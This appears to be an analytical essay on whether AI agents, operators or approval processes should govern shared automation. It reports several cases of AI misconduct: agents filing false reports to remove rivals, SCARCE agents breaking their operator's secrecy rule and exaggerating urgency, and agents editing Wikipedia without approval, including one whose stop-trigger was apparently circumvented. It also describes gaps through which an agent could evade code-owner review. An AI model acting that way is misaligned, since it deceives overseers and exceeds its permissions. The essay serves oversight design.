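The experiments used three simulated environments, each run for 15 rounds. Marketing agents competed for votes from simulated users, chatbots competed to give the preferred answer, and fishing agents shared a lake whose stock could collapse. Half the agents in each population were well behaved. The other half either ran on models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code or had prompts that encouraged ruthless competition. At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent.

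Some of the fine-tuned agents reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors, but their reports at the lake were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the agents were being strategic. Removing any rival helps a marketing agent, whereas a fishing agent gains most from removing rivals that take too many fish. Agents prompted to win no matter what were less selective about whom they reported, and their false reports emptied most of the fishery within three rounds.

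The researchers then tried four other mechanisms. The first had a small language model check each report before anyone was removed. The second, called Backfire, also removed the reporter if the check rejected the report. This deterred abuse but punished honest mistakes just as severely. The other two gave each agent a reputation, which determined how much its reports counted. In the more successful of these, EscRepVote, an agent with *v* valid reports and *f* false ones has the reputation

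(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

where *k* sets how heavily false reports count. Every agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. If *k* is 3, one false report lowers the reputation to 1/3, and the agent's next report triggers a check only if other reports against the same target add enough weight. The agent would need six valid reports to get back to 2/3. After two false reports it would need 18. The simpler reputation rule, RepVote, counts valid and false reports equally, so the agent would need only two and four. That makes it easy for an agent to mix in some honest reports and carry on abusing the system.

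Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism on how well it removed violators while sparing other agents. A score of 1 means a mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The first three columns below show results with fine-tuned agents, and the last shows each mechanism's lowest score across all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of 12 |
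|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and usually cost less to run than checking every report. Backfire did better against agents explicitly told to abuse the reporting system, so the best choice depends partly on which kind of bad agent the designer expects. The experiments did not include agents that tried to deceive the checking model, and such deception could weaken every mechanism that relies on that model.

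Defenders of fixed rules can take some encouragement from these results. The remedy for an exploitable rule was a better rule that the agents still could not renegotiate. If they could have voted on the formula, half of them would have had an interest in weakening it. Because the agents could not rewrite the mechanism halfway through a run, the researchers could also compare five mechanisms under the same conditions before recommending one.

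The same reply addresses part of the problem of stale rules. A rule can be fixed for the agents while its operator can still revise it between runs or when someone reports a fault. This works only if the operator is paying attention, and a legacy bot has no such operator. The rule's purpose also matters. A credit check protects a seller even when buyers find it inconvenient, but a reconciler that restores an old timeout may protect nobody. The case for holding firm is weak if the engineer who chose the timeout has left and no one else depends on it.

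## The view that agents should be able to change the automation

On this view, agents should be able to change a setting themselves through a procedure that the software is built to follow. One reason is that whoever works under a rule finds out first when it fails. If a reconciler keeps restoring a timeout that no longer suits anybody, the agents whose jobs it cuts short will probably notice before any person does. Another reason is that without such a procedure, even a unanimous agreement on a longer timeout is only a request, because the reconciler will keep restoring the old one until its stored description changes.

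### Ostrom and the users of the commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made a similar case for people. She studied common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water, which many people use and can together exhaust. She found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that had managed theirs without a private owner or central control, although game theory predicted that users acting in their own interest would ruin such a resource. *Beyond Markets and States*, based on her Nobel lecture of December 2009, describes laboratory experiments in which anonymous participants overharvest when they cannot communicate. Once they can talk, they take less and earn more together, even though nothing they say is binding. Studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also led her to doubt that governments always protect a resource better than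 its users do.

In 1990 Ostrom set out eight principles that distinguished the lasting institutions she studied from those that failed. One is that the people affected by the everyday rules take part in choosing and changing them. Another is that outside authorities do not challenge the users' control over their own institution. A reconciler that reverses an agreement among agents has much the same effect as an official who overturns a village's watering rota, although the reconciler is not acting on a judgment about who should govern.

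Ostrom also found that these institutions had rules at three levels. Operational rules cover who takes water and when, collective-choice rules cover how the group changes the operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who may shape the collective-choice rules. Operational rules are the easiest to change and constitutional rules the hardest. On a server, the timeout would be an operational rule, the procedure for changing it would be a collective-choice rule, and the choice of who designs that procedure would be a constitutional one. Someone could therefore believe that agents should control the timeout without believing that they should control all the rules above it.

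### Protocols that agents change while using them

Designers of multi-agent systems had mostly fixed the rules before any agent started running. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (2010) criticised this practice for leaving no way to change them at run time. It dealt with open systems, in which agents come from parties with competing interests and nobody can inspect the agents' internal states.

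The computer scientist Alexander Artikis developed a framework in which agents following a protocol, such as one for sharing out water, can start a meta-protocol to change it. They can start a further protocol above that to change the meta-protocol. Separate transition rules specify who may start a change, which roles the participants take and which parts of the protocol can be changed. The agents can choose only among options the designers have allowed, so two ways of admitting members and two ways of expelling them give four possible versions of the protocol.

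*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) uses this framework to turn six of Ostrom's eight principles into rules that a computer can execute. The rules are in the Event Calculus, a logical language for recording which facts are true at a given time and which actions make them true or false.

Their rules separate capability, power and permission. An agent outside the institution may be capable of sending a demand for water, but it lacks the power to make that demand count, so the institution treats the message as noise. An agent can also have a power that it is not permitted to use. Under one setting, the agent in charge of expulsions has the power to remove any member but is permitted to do so only after repeated offences.

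### One rule change from ballot to allocation

Pitt and colleagues illustrate a rule change with three agents, *a*, *b* and *c*. Agent *c* is the head, which hands out the resource, and the current method is a queue. Suppose, to add some numbers, that the pool holds 100 units and that *c* has asked for 60, *a* for 50 and *b* for 30, in that order. The queue gives *c* its 60. Agent *a*'s request would bring the total to 110, so *a* and *b* get nothing and 40 units go unused. The group then changes the method:

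1. The head opens a ballot on the allocation method, which gives each member the power to vote once.
2. Agent *a* votes for rationing, which caps what any agent can receive.
3. Agent *b* votes for rationing too.
4. The head closes the ballot.
5. The head declares rationing the winner, as the counting rule obliges it to do.

The declaration changes a single stored fact, the name of the allocation method. The head's power to allocate depends on that fact. With a ration of 33 units, the head can now give 33 to itself, 33 to *a* and 30 to *b*, for a total of 96. It no longer has the power to give itself 60. No engineer had to edit the program, because the designers had connected the vote to the allocation in advance. A server could work the same way if the result of the agents' vote went straight into the file that the reconciler reads.

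In simulations, Pitt and colleagues found that the principles helped institutions last and keep their members. But they satisfied the principle about outside authorities by leaving such authorities out of the model, so nothing in the simulation could override the members' decisions. The results support letting a group adapt its own rules, but do not show how it would fare against a program controlled by someone outside the group.

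### A tax vote in Minecraft

Project Sid (2024), an early experiment with language models, gave agents a vote on a law. The company Altera placed its agents in the video game Minecraft under a written constitution that required them to put a fifth of their goods into a community chest at set tax times. Some agents were assigned to campaign for or against the tax. Another agent, the election manager, collected the agents' opinions, turned them into proposed amendments and ran the vote. The amended text then replaced the old law.

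The researchers decided which law could be amended, when the votes took place and which agents had special roles. The agents carried their own goods to the chest, so the tax depended on their compliance. The vote therefore changed a written norm that agents could still disobey, not a program that would have overridden them.

### Ballots that set a schedule

SCARCE, published in October 2026, comes closer to what this view recommends, because the agents' votes determined what a scheduler did. Each of the five workers combined two agents, a solver that wrote the code and a negotiator that bargained for time on the shared machine. After the vote, the worker in first place started at once, and the next started as soon as the first finished, even if it finished early. Each worker paid its own bid. The agents were instructed to rank mainly by price, but no program enforced this, so they could choose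 a different order.

Kumar and colleagues examined more than 1,500 trajectories (step-by-step records of agents at work) from eight models. They used three language models as judges to sort the agents' behaviour into 21 categories. For four of these behaviours, the table gives the percentage of negotiation rounds in the first task in which each appeared.

| Model | Trading favours | Forming coalitions | Making rules | Excluding others |
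|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 19 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 5 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best evidence that agents notice when a rule fails comes from a GLM-5.3 run in which ranking by price would have ended one worker's task. That worker needed 120 seconds and had under 400 left. The highest bidder wanted 300 seconds, so if it went first, the worker with less time would not finish until second 420, which was too late. Seven rounds earlier, the group had unanimously allowed an exception for a worker in this position. Two of the other workers now cited that exception and ranked the endangered worker first. This would delay the highest bidder by 120 seconds, and it had roughly 1,380 left.

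The exception worked only because agents revealed how much time they had. Their instructions required them to keep this private, so they broke one of the operator's rules to improve on another. Other agents couldn't check the figure. In a different run, a worker won support for first place by reporting that it had 0.7 seconds to spare. Once a group makes exceptions for urgent cases, any agent that wants an early slot has a reason to exaggerate its urgency.

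### What the agents' memory depended on

The finding that GLM-5.3 agents made such deals only when they had memory is weaker than it looks, because agents without memory were instructed not to act as though anyone had said anything before. That instruction alone would discourage them from mentioning old favours.

When the agents had a history, a language model condensed the older rounds. Its instructions were to keep any promise about a future round close to verbatim, along with any agreed method for breaking ties. Part of the infrastructure therefore preserved the agents' norms. If the summariser had kept only the final schedules, the agents might have forgotten their promises without deciding to break them.

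Even with this help, agents tended to drop their alliances and outbid each other late in a run. GLM-5.3's median winning bid rose from 350 credits in the first quarter of the run to 625 in the last, and Kimi K3's rose from 300 to 875. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the report each worker received after a task contributed to this, because it included advice to abandon any strategy that had not finished the job. No model completed a program in the first task, so almost every strategy, including keeping promises, would have counted as a failure.

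### Keeping a promise and losing the vote

An agent in SCARCE could promise another agent its vote but could not guarantee the result. Kumar and colleagues do not specify how the scheduler combined the ballots, but suppose it ordered workers by their average position. Worker A has bid the most but owes worker B first place for an earlier favour. A and B both rank B first and A second, while the other three workers rank by price, putting A first and B second. A's average position is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A goes first, and B does not get what it was owed even though A kept its promise. If one of the other three had swapped A and B on its ballot, B would have gone first.

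At least one agent saw that this could be convenient. It planned to honour a commitment in its ballot while expecting the combined vote to put it third anyway, and called this "slightly sneaky but honest". In smaller contests, a promise between two agents could decide the outcome. In a GLM-5.3 round with three candidates, two workers tied, each with 350 credits for 240 seconds. One had yielded first place in the previous round in return for support at their next tie. The other at first argued for going ahead again but then honoured the deal, so two of the three ballots followed it.

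Kumar and colleagues give no figure for how often the combined vote defeated a promise. An agent that lost out this way could easily suspect its partner of cheating unless it could see the partner's ballot. Publishing the ballots along with the schedule would let it check, without giving agents any new power over the scheduler.

A scheduler can also disregard an agreement because of how it reads a form. Workers had to enter their desired position, time and bid in three named fields, and the instructions warned that the system would silently drop a bid described only in prose. In one Opus 5 round, worker 2 left all three fields blank, although its solver had asked for about 150 seconds and had not yet received a slot in that task. Three other workers still ranked it fourth out of five, and one of them set aside time to match its request. Another told worker 2 that the blank form was probably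 a formatting error.

If the scheduler treated blank fields as the instructions implied, it would have dropped worker 2 despite the others' ballots. Kumar and colleagues do not report whether the worker got its slot. This is the closest case in SCARCE to a conflict between a negotiated norm and scripted automation, and the operator had no interest at stake. The other agents had understood what worker 2 needed. A scheduler that accepted a correction backed by most of the ballots would have solved the problem.

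### The five-minute limit and the default

The agents had no such influence over the 300-second limit on each slot. A worker whose build needs 400 seconds has to request a second slot. If the other four workers each take a full slot in between, the worker waits 1,200 seconds, and waiting counts against its deadline. The first slot and the wait together would use up the 25 minutes.

If the agents had been able to vote, they might reasonably have raised the limit. But Kumar and colleagues wanted the limit both to prevent a monopoly and to produce more rounds of negotiation to study. The agents' instructions included the limit but not these reasons. Agents can observe how a rule disadvantages them, but they may be unable to work out its purpose. An amendment procedure would work better if operators recorded the purpose of each setting next to its value.

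When time spent negotiating counted against the deadline, some agents regarded it as a "negotiation tax" and stayed out. The scheduler then used its default allocation, which could divide time inefficiently or leave a worker with none because it had too little information about what each worker needed. Kumar and colleagues responded by stopping the clock during negotiation. The agents' behaviour exposed a bad rule, as this view would predict, but it was the researchers who interpreted that behaviour and changed the rule.

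### When the agents' own rules go stale

Agents are not always willing to amend their own rules either. In one Kimi K3 run, the group had agreed to break ties in price in a fixed order: shorter request, then tighter deadline, then seniority. Three rounds later, two workers tied at the maximum bid of 1,000 credits. Worker 5 wanted 120 seconds and had about 225 left before its deadline, while Worker 2 wanted 150 and had about 152 left. For the first time, the two main tie-breakers favored different workers.

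Worker 2 asked to go first, as an exception to the agreed order. It could then use its full 150 seconds and leave 75 for worker 5, enough for some progress. Under the agreed order, worker 2 would get only 32 seconds, too few for the test it had to run. The exception would have given the pair 225 seconds of machine time instead of 152. Worker 5 replied that it had yielded under the same rule in an earlier round, and that "a convention that only binds when it favors you isn't a convention". Two workers that had run out of time, and so had nothing to gain, also applied the agreed order and favoured worker 5.

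Worker 2 probably had the better argument about the schedule. The others still had reason to be wary, because the agent that discovers a rule's flaw is often the one that would benefit from changing it. They could have agreed to amend the rule from the next round onwards, before anyone knew who would gain. That would have addressed their suspicion, but too late to help worker 2.

Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the agents' rules helped or harmed the group as a whole, and there is little evidence either way. One GLM-5.2 agent blamed late positions and deals to take turns for ruining two workers' previous tasks, and said it had itself spent over 1,000 seconds in the queue. It was arguing for an earlier slot at the time, so its account may be slanted.

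### Rules that never came to a vote

In each of these systems, people decided which rules the agents could change. Pitt and colleagues fixed the role of head and some of the voting methods. Altera chose the law and the election procedure. In SCARCE, the researchers controlled the slot limit, the form, the method of combining ballots and the length of the agents' memory. Chen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in studies of simulated societies. Even studies that model coalitions or failing institutions usually allow only a limited set of rules.

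Settings like these can determine how much agents govern themselves. When Kumar and colleagues let agents revise their bids during a negotiation, the share of negotiation records in which agents made or cited rules rose from 33% in the first task to 73% in the third. When bids were fixed, the share fell from 48% to 37%. The researchers attribute the rise to agents finding repeated revision burdensome and turning to established rules to avoid it.

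Some of this control is unavoidable. A group cannot vote without a method of counting votes, and if it votes on the method, it needs another method for that. Ostrom's communities also changed their rules while other rules stayed fixed for the time being. So the practical disagreement is over which levels of rules agents should be able to change. The experiments give some support for letting agents choose an allocation method or an order of work within limits. None of the experiments let agents remove the limits, so they provide no evidence about doing that.

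Ostrom's principle also applies to parties outside the negotiation. In up to 6% of rounds, depending on the model, agents in SCARCE formed coalitions that favoured a partner over another worker with a similar request. This arrangement affected the excluded worker, who had no part in making it. Kumar and colleagues warn that if only the most capable models can join such coalitions, people who use cheaper agents could lose out systematically.

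The farmers Ostrom studied also had their own harvests at stake when they agreed on a rota, whereas an agent that gives up a slot to keep a promise uses up its user's time. If everyone a rule affects should have a say in it, users have at least as strong a claim to a vote as their agents, but they had no vote in SCARCE.

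## The view that people should approve changes to the automation

Scripted automation always acts on someone's behalf. An engineer chose the timeout that a reconciler restores, and a company answers to its customers if a bad timeout takes their service down. Supporters of this view conclude that a person with that kind of responsibility should decide when the automation changes. Agents may report a problem, propose a new value and explain what they have agreed, but they should then wait for that person's decision.

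Agents that reason as well as people may still not know what a setting is for, as with the slot limit in SCARCE. A unanimous vote also adds little assurance when all the voters run on the same model, because they are likely to overlook the same things. A person who will have to repair any damage has a strong reason to ask who else depends on the setting's old value.

Jimmy Wales, the cofounder of Wikipedia, took a similar position in June 2026. In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, he suggests that AI agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, but rules out letting AI edit directly because nobody can trust it enough. Wikipedia probably has the longest public record of automation working alongside negotiated norms. But people negotiated those norms, and most of the bots were simple scripts, so the record is better evidence about approval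 by people than about how AI agents would respond to it.

### Approval, trials and blocks

English Wikipedia has had a Bot Approvals Group in some form since 2004 (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*). Its members include people who write bots and people who do not. The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy requires an operator to describe exactly what a bot will do and to show that the community wants the task done. The group usually approves a short trial first. The operator must supervise the trial, run the bot slowly enough for others to check its edits, and repair any mistakes.

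Approval covers only the task in the request. An operator whose bot removes deleted categories from articles would need new approval to have it remove deleted files too, but could make minor adjustments without asking. The operator remains responsible for the bot after the trial and has to answer complaints about it.

If a bot malfunctions, editors can often switch it off with a stop button on its user page. Any administrator can also block a bot that runs without approval or goes beyond its approved task. English Wikipedia had about 1,250 administrators in 2017, so somebody could usually stop a bot even while its operator was asleep.

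### The bot that signed other people's comments

One of the best-documented disputes about a Wikipedia bot concerned a minor guideline that asks editors to sign their comments on talk pages, where they discuss articles. Typing four tildes adds a name and time automatically, but many people left their comments unsigned, and other editors sometimes added the missing details by hand. Stuart Geiger's *The Lives of Bots* (2011) describes what happened when an editor called Hagerman wrote a bot to do this.

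Hagerman applied for approval of HagermanBot at the start of December 2006. One member of the approvals group asked for a proof of concept and a technical detail, and approved the bot about 24 hours later. No other editor took part. The bot signed 790 comments on its first day and made just over 5,000 edits in the next five days.

An editor called Sensemaker preferred to sign by typing that name instead of the tildes. HagermanBot did not count this as a signature and added its own notice, which Sensemaker usually deleted. When Sensemaker complained, Hagerman agreed within ten minutes to make an exception, and soon changed the code. But Hagerman withdrew the exception after another editor argued that discussions needed timestamps.

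Hagerman's supporters cited the guideline, the group's approval and the long-standing habit of adding missing signatures. Critics replied that having a bot enforce a rule instantly on everybody changes the rule, and that Hagerman needed a consensus for that change. Rich Farmbrough, another editor, thought Hagerman had interpreted the guideline correctly but should let people opt out anyway. Hagerman agreed the next day. Farmbrough later created a general tag for marking pages that bots should leave alone, and the approvals group came to expect many new bots to comply with it.

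This episode counts against the view that approval by a responsible person is enough. The reviewer had checked that the bot worked, but not whether people who signed their comments in other ways would accept it, and many of them discovered the bot only when it edited their comments. The owner of a server's settings could make the same mistake by checking that a new timeout is valid without asking whose jobs rely on the old one. However, the critics knew who ran the bot and where to appeal, and they got a change within days. The 2024 policy warns that agreements among small groups on quiet pages have often caused controversy, and it encourages operators to notify the people a bot may affect.

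### How often Wikipedia's bots fight

If approval worked badly, Wikipedia's bots might constantly undo one another's work. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) appeared to find this in *Even Good Bots Fight*. They counted reverts, edits that restore an earlier version of an article, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. Bots averaged 185 reverts of other bots on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia. Some disputes lasted for years.

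These totals are high partly because bots make so many edits. On English Wikipedia, about one in 500 bot edits reverted another bot, whereas about one in 13 human edits reverted another person. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions. They believed this disagreement had ended after 2013, when a shared database called Wikidata began to provide those links.

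Geiger and Halfaker repeated the analysis with seven language editions and data up to 2016. They found 561,936 cases in which one bot reverted another on an article. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot back on that article. The reverts could still have been harmful, since a reconciler that ends an agreement with a single correction would produce the same pattern. Geiger and Halfaker therefore investigated individual cases and used the summaries that bots leave with their edits to classify the rest.

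Nearly 96% of the reverts were routine work on links. For example, when editors rename an article, an old title may lead to a second old title before it reaches the article. Bots fix this by pointing the first title directly at the new name. If editors later change the name back, another bot points the title back. This counts as a revert, although each bot was following the editors' latest decision at the time.

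Even the largest apparent attack, in which Addbot reversed 146,614 contributions by other bots in March 2013, was routine. The approvals group had given Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, permission to remove links that Wikidata had made redundant, and he had also consulted other language editions of Wikipedia.

Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts were real conflicts, with 4% as an upper limit. Both were long-standing Wikipedia contributors, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. They had some reason to defend Wikipedia's system, but they published their data and code so that others could check the result.

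Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every conflict that the two researchers examined, though not always quickly. Mathbot and FrescoBot changed the format of the same links back and forth 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012. Their developers did not disagree about the format, and nobody noticed the problem for over two years. In 2016 a bug led AnomieBOT and CyberBot II to revert each other 396 times across 15 pages, until CyberBot II's developer disabled the bot and fixed its code.

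One of the conflicts closely resembles a reconciler overriding an agreement, though people had made this one. In August 2009 editors decided to move articles from the category "Super NES games" to one with the console's full name. An administrator instructed Cydebot to move them but forgot to update the page for the longer name, which still redirected to the shorter one. RussBot followed that redirect and moved the articles back, and Cydebot then moved them again. RussBot had approval and was working as intended, but the administrator had entered the editors' decision in only one of the two places where the bots got their instructions. The conflict was short because RussBot's developer was watching its edits and removed the outdated redirect.

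### AI agents arrive on Wikipedia

In March 2026 Wikipedia's editors had to apply these rules to an AI agent. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that an account of that name wrote several articles before editors recognised the text as AI-generated. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Claude, and an administrator blocked it. In *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) accepted the block as fair because it had edited at scale without applying for approval. Gizmodo, citing the agent's blog, reports that the operator told the agent to edit Wikipedia but that the agent chose the articles and made the changes without human approval.

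The case also showed how hard it can be to find a responsible operator. The agent volunteered a person's full name, but editors had to consider whether the name was correct and whether publishing it broke their privacy rules. One editor tried to stop the agent with a string of text designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude. This worked the first time but failed later, and the editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. Wikipedia's own software enforced the administrator's block, so the block did not depend on the operator's cooperation.

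Wikipedia's rules for bots grew out of concern about the speed and volume of their edits, but an agent can edit at a human pace. Some editors argue that the existing rule against bot-like editing already covers agents. Later in March, the community adopted a stricter guideline on AI-generated text. According to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Reporters' Lab), editors may still use a language model to suggest refinements to their own writing if a person reviews them and the model adds no content.

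Neither rule stops an agent that never asks for approval and that nobody recognises. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying that the edits were not on pages visible to general readers. Wikipedia is especially exposed because almost anyone can edit it. A company can enforce approval more strictly on its own servers, where it controls who has an account and what each account may change.

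### Owners for workflow files

Software teams can require approval for changes to the repository that holds their automation. On GitHub, an administrator can protect the main branch so that nobody adds changes to it directly. People and agents then make changes on a separate branch and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge those changes into the main branch.

On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS lists the people or teams who own particular files. When a pull request changes one of those files, GitHub requests a review from the owner, and an administrator can require the owner's approval before merging. Teams can apply this rule to workflow files and to the stored settings that a reconciler restores.

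Suppose the agents with the two-hour agreement want a longer timeout. One of them opens a pull request that sets the new value and explains the agreement. The owner checks who else relies on the old timeout and approves the change. Once the change reaches the main branch, the reconciler starts maintaining the new value.

Administrators have to close some gaps for this to work. If nobody owns the CODEOWNERS file, an agent could propose deleting an entry, get an ordinary review, and later change the setting that entry protected without the owner's approval. GitHub prevents authors from approving their own pull requests, but an agent that shares a reviewer's account could still record an approval that no person gave.

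### How often people accept agents' changes

Several recent studies measure how often agents' proposals pass this kind of review. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, analysed about 33,600 pull requests by five coding agents in public GitHub repositories. Of these, 2,383 changed settings for CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), the automation that tests and releases software. Projects merged 67.8% of the pull requests that changed these settings and 71.8% of the others. The rates varied much more between agents:

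| Agent | CI/CD changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 77.0% | 82.9% |
| Devin | 63.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Code | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Cursor | 60.0% | 65.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 58.7% | 40.9% |

The lower overall acceptance rate for CI/CD changes does not show that reviewers were stricter about them. Three of the five agents had a higher rate for CI/CD changes than for others, although for Claude Code the difference could easily be due to chance. The overall rate depends heavily on Codex, which had the highest acceptance rate and wrote 21,799 of the pull requests, according to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026). The two studies' figures imply that Codex wrote at most half of the CI/CD changes but about two-thirds of the rest, so its high acceptance rate raises the average more for the rest.

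*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* sorted the pull requests by purpose and found a merge rate of 79% for CI tasks and 74% for build tasks (those concerning how software is assembled from its code). The CI figure is higher than Ghaleb's, probably because Ghaleb counted every pull request that touched a CI/CD file, including large ones with a different main purpose.

Projects tend to accept people's changes more often than agents'. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found the same pattern within individual repositories for changes to the files that software uses to set up servers and other infrastructure. The gap was clearest for upgrades, at about 14 percentage points. Comparing agents and people across all repositories can hide such a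 gap, because some agents work mostly in repositories that accept more changes from everyone.

In Ghaleb's data, 768 of the 2,383 pull requests with CI/CD changes were not merged. All of those changes could have taken effect if the agents had been able to change the automation directly. However, reviewers did not necessarily prevent 768 failures. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* attributes most rejections to circumstances such as another developer having already made the change, or the pull request being too large or opened only as a test. These studies do not record whether agents had agreed on a change among themselves, so they cannot show how reviewers treat a negotiated norm.

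### Slow reviews and missing owners

The most obvious objection is that people are slower than agents. If the owner takes 45 minutes to approve the new timeout and the reconciler needs up to 3 more to apply it, the agents get at least 72 of their 120 minutes. If the owner replies the next morning, the agreement has already expired, and an approval would only create a setting that somebody has to undo. Contested decisions can take much longer. Wikipedia's editors spent two months and 17,500 words debating which pages Mathbot should link to.

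An owner can shorten the wait by approving a range in advance. The owner might let agents choose any timeout between 10 and 60 minutes and review only requests outside those limits. Wikipedia's bot operators can similarly adjust a bot within its approved task. This works for changes the owner can foresee, but an unusual request would still have to wait.

Owners also leave. Under the 2024 policy, a Wikipedia bot loses its approval after two years of inactivity if its operator has been inactive too, so the rule does not cover a bot that keeps running after its operator has left. Editors would have to notice a problem, try to contact the operator, and then seek a block or a review of the bot's approval. A company can reduce this risk by assigning ownership to a team instead of one employee and reassigning it when people leave, but someone still has to take responsibility for automation that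 already has no owner.

Even an owner who responds may approve changes without examining them carefully. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found that developers often merged agents' changes to build files with little intervention, though some of the agents' code had faults, such as passwords or other credentials written into the files. A quick approval does not prove that nobody read the change, but as agents submit more requests, reviewers will have less time for each one, and some may approve them out of habit.

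Trial runs partly solve this problem because they let a reviewer judge a change by its effects. An owner could try the new timeout on one server for an hour and see whether any jobs fail before applying it to the others. This would catch a fault that appears quickly, but not one that affects only a monthly job.

### A power to pause

Wikipedia gives many more people the power to stop a bot than to change it. Normally only the operator edits a bot's code, but any administrator can block its account. This makes sense because a mistaken pause usually causes some delay and is easy to reverse, whereas a bad change may do lasting damage before anyone notices. An owner could likewise let agents pause some automation immediately while they wait for a decision on changing it.

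A pause affects each kind of automation differently. If agents pause a reconciler for one setting, their own value stays in place, so a two-hour pause is enough to carry out a two-hour agreement. Pausing a scheduler could leave every agent without machine time, including those that had no part in the agreement. Pausing a gate that checks agents' commands would either stop all work or remove the check. The owner therefore needs to decide in advance which programs agents may pause, and exclude those meant to restrain the agents.

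Agents could also misuse a pause by renewing it indefinitely, which would amount to changing the setting without approval. To prevent this, the owner could limit each pause to two hours, have the system notify a person when the pause starts, and allow no second pause until that person responds. If nobody responds, the reconciler restores the old value when the pause ends. The agents would have completed their two-hour agreement by then, but somebody with the authority to do so would still have to approve a longer one.

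## The view that automation should be built to take account of agreements

Two programs can undo each other's work even when the people behind them have no disagreement. Strimzi is software that runs the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, a platform for managing applications across many servers. Some Kubernetes clusters also run Kyverno, which can attach a note to every object on the platform. Strimzi deleted the note when it rebuilt objects from a stored description that lacked it (Strimzi, 2026). Kyverno could then add the note again, and the cycle could repeat. Strimzi had no record that the note belonged to another tool, and its developers had no objection to it.

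Supporters of this view think many overrides happen because the automation has no way to look up what the agents agreed, as when a reconciler restores an old timeout. If its designers give it a place to check for agreements, the conflict disappears without anyone having to settle whether agents or operators should have the final say. The agents need no power to rewrite the reconciler, and no person has to be awake to approve a two-hour change. Wikipedia's opt-out tag works this way, since a bot only has to check for the tag and its operator need not share the editor's reasons for adding it.

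### Leases and numbered tokens

One place to record an agreement is a lease. Because it expires, an agent that crashes cannot hold a resource forever. But expiry alone is not safe, as Kleppmann (2016) shows with an example of two programs writing to the same storage. With some times added, and agents in place of the programs, it runs as follows:

1. At 0 seconds, agent A takes a 60-second lease on a settings file. The lock service, the program that grants leases, gives it a token with the number 33.
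2. At 5 seconds, before writing anything, A stalls for 90 seconds.
3. At 60 seconds, A's lease lapses.
4. At 70 seconds, agent B takes the lease and gets token 34, because each new token is higher than the last.
5. At 80 seconds, B writes to the file. The storage records 34 as the highest token it has accepted.
6. At 95 seconds, A resumes without realising that its lease has lapsed, and sends its write with token 33. The storage refuses it.

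The storage has to compare the tokens, because A's write could arrive late even if A checked the time just before writing. A could stall between the check and the write, or the network could delay the write. Kleppmann cites a GitHub incident in which messages arrived about 90 seconds late. Even with the comparison, the storage would accept A's late write if B had not yet sent anything, so B should present its new token as soon as it has the lease.

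The same mechanism could protect the agents' two-hour agreement. Suppose the reconciler last wrote the timeout with token 33, and the agents then take a lease with token 34. While the lease lasts, the lock service gives the reconciler no new token and the storage rejects its old one. When the lease ends, the reconciler gets token 35 and restores the stored value. The agents could also take ten-minute leases and keep renewing them. If they all crashed or forgot the agreement, the reconciler would regain control within ten minutes.

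Some agreements do not need tokens. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that avoid duplicated work from locks that prevent damage. If a lease fails and two agents run the same tests, the cost may be a few cents, and a simple lock on one server is good enough. If both rewrite the same database, they may corrupt it, and operators cannot assume that a lock service will prevent this. Kleppmann was criticising Redlock, which grants leases across several servers but produces no rising number to use as a token. Redlock's author published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann stood by the criticism.

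### Twenty agents and one file

Cursor's shared task file shows which lock problems a lease would solve. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents using the file had equal status. They held locks too long or forgot to release them, and sometimes failed while holding a lock or tried to take one they already had.

A lease would free a lock whose holder had crashed or forgotten it. It would not have stopped the agents that edited the file without taking the lock, unless the storage rejected their writes. Agents would also still have to queue, and the twenty agents spent most of their time waiting even when the locks worked.

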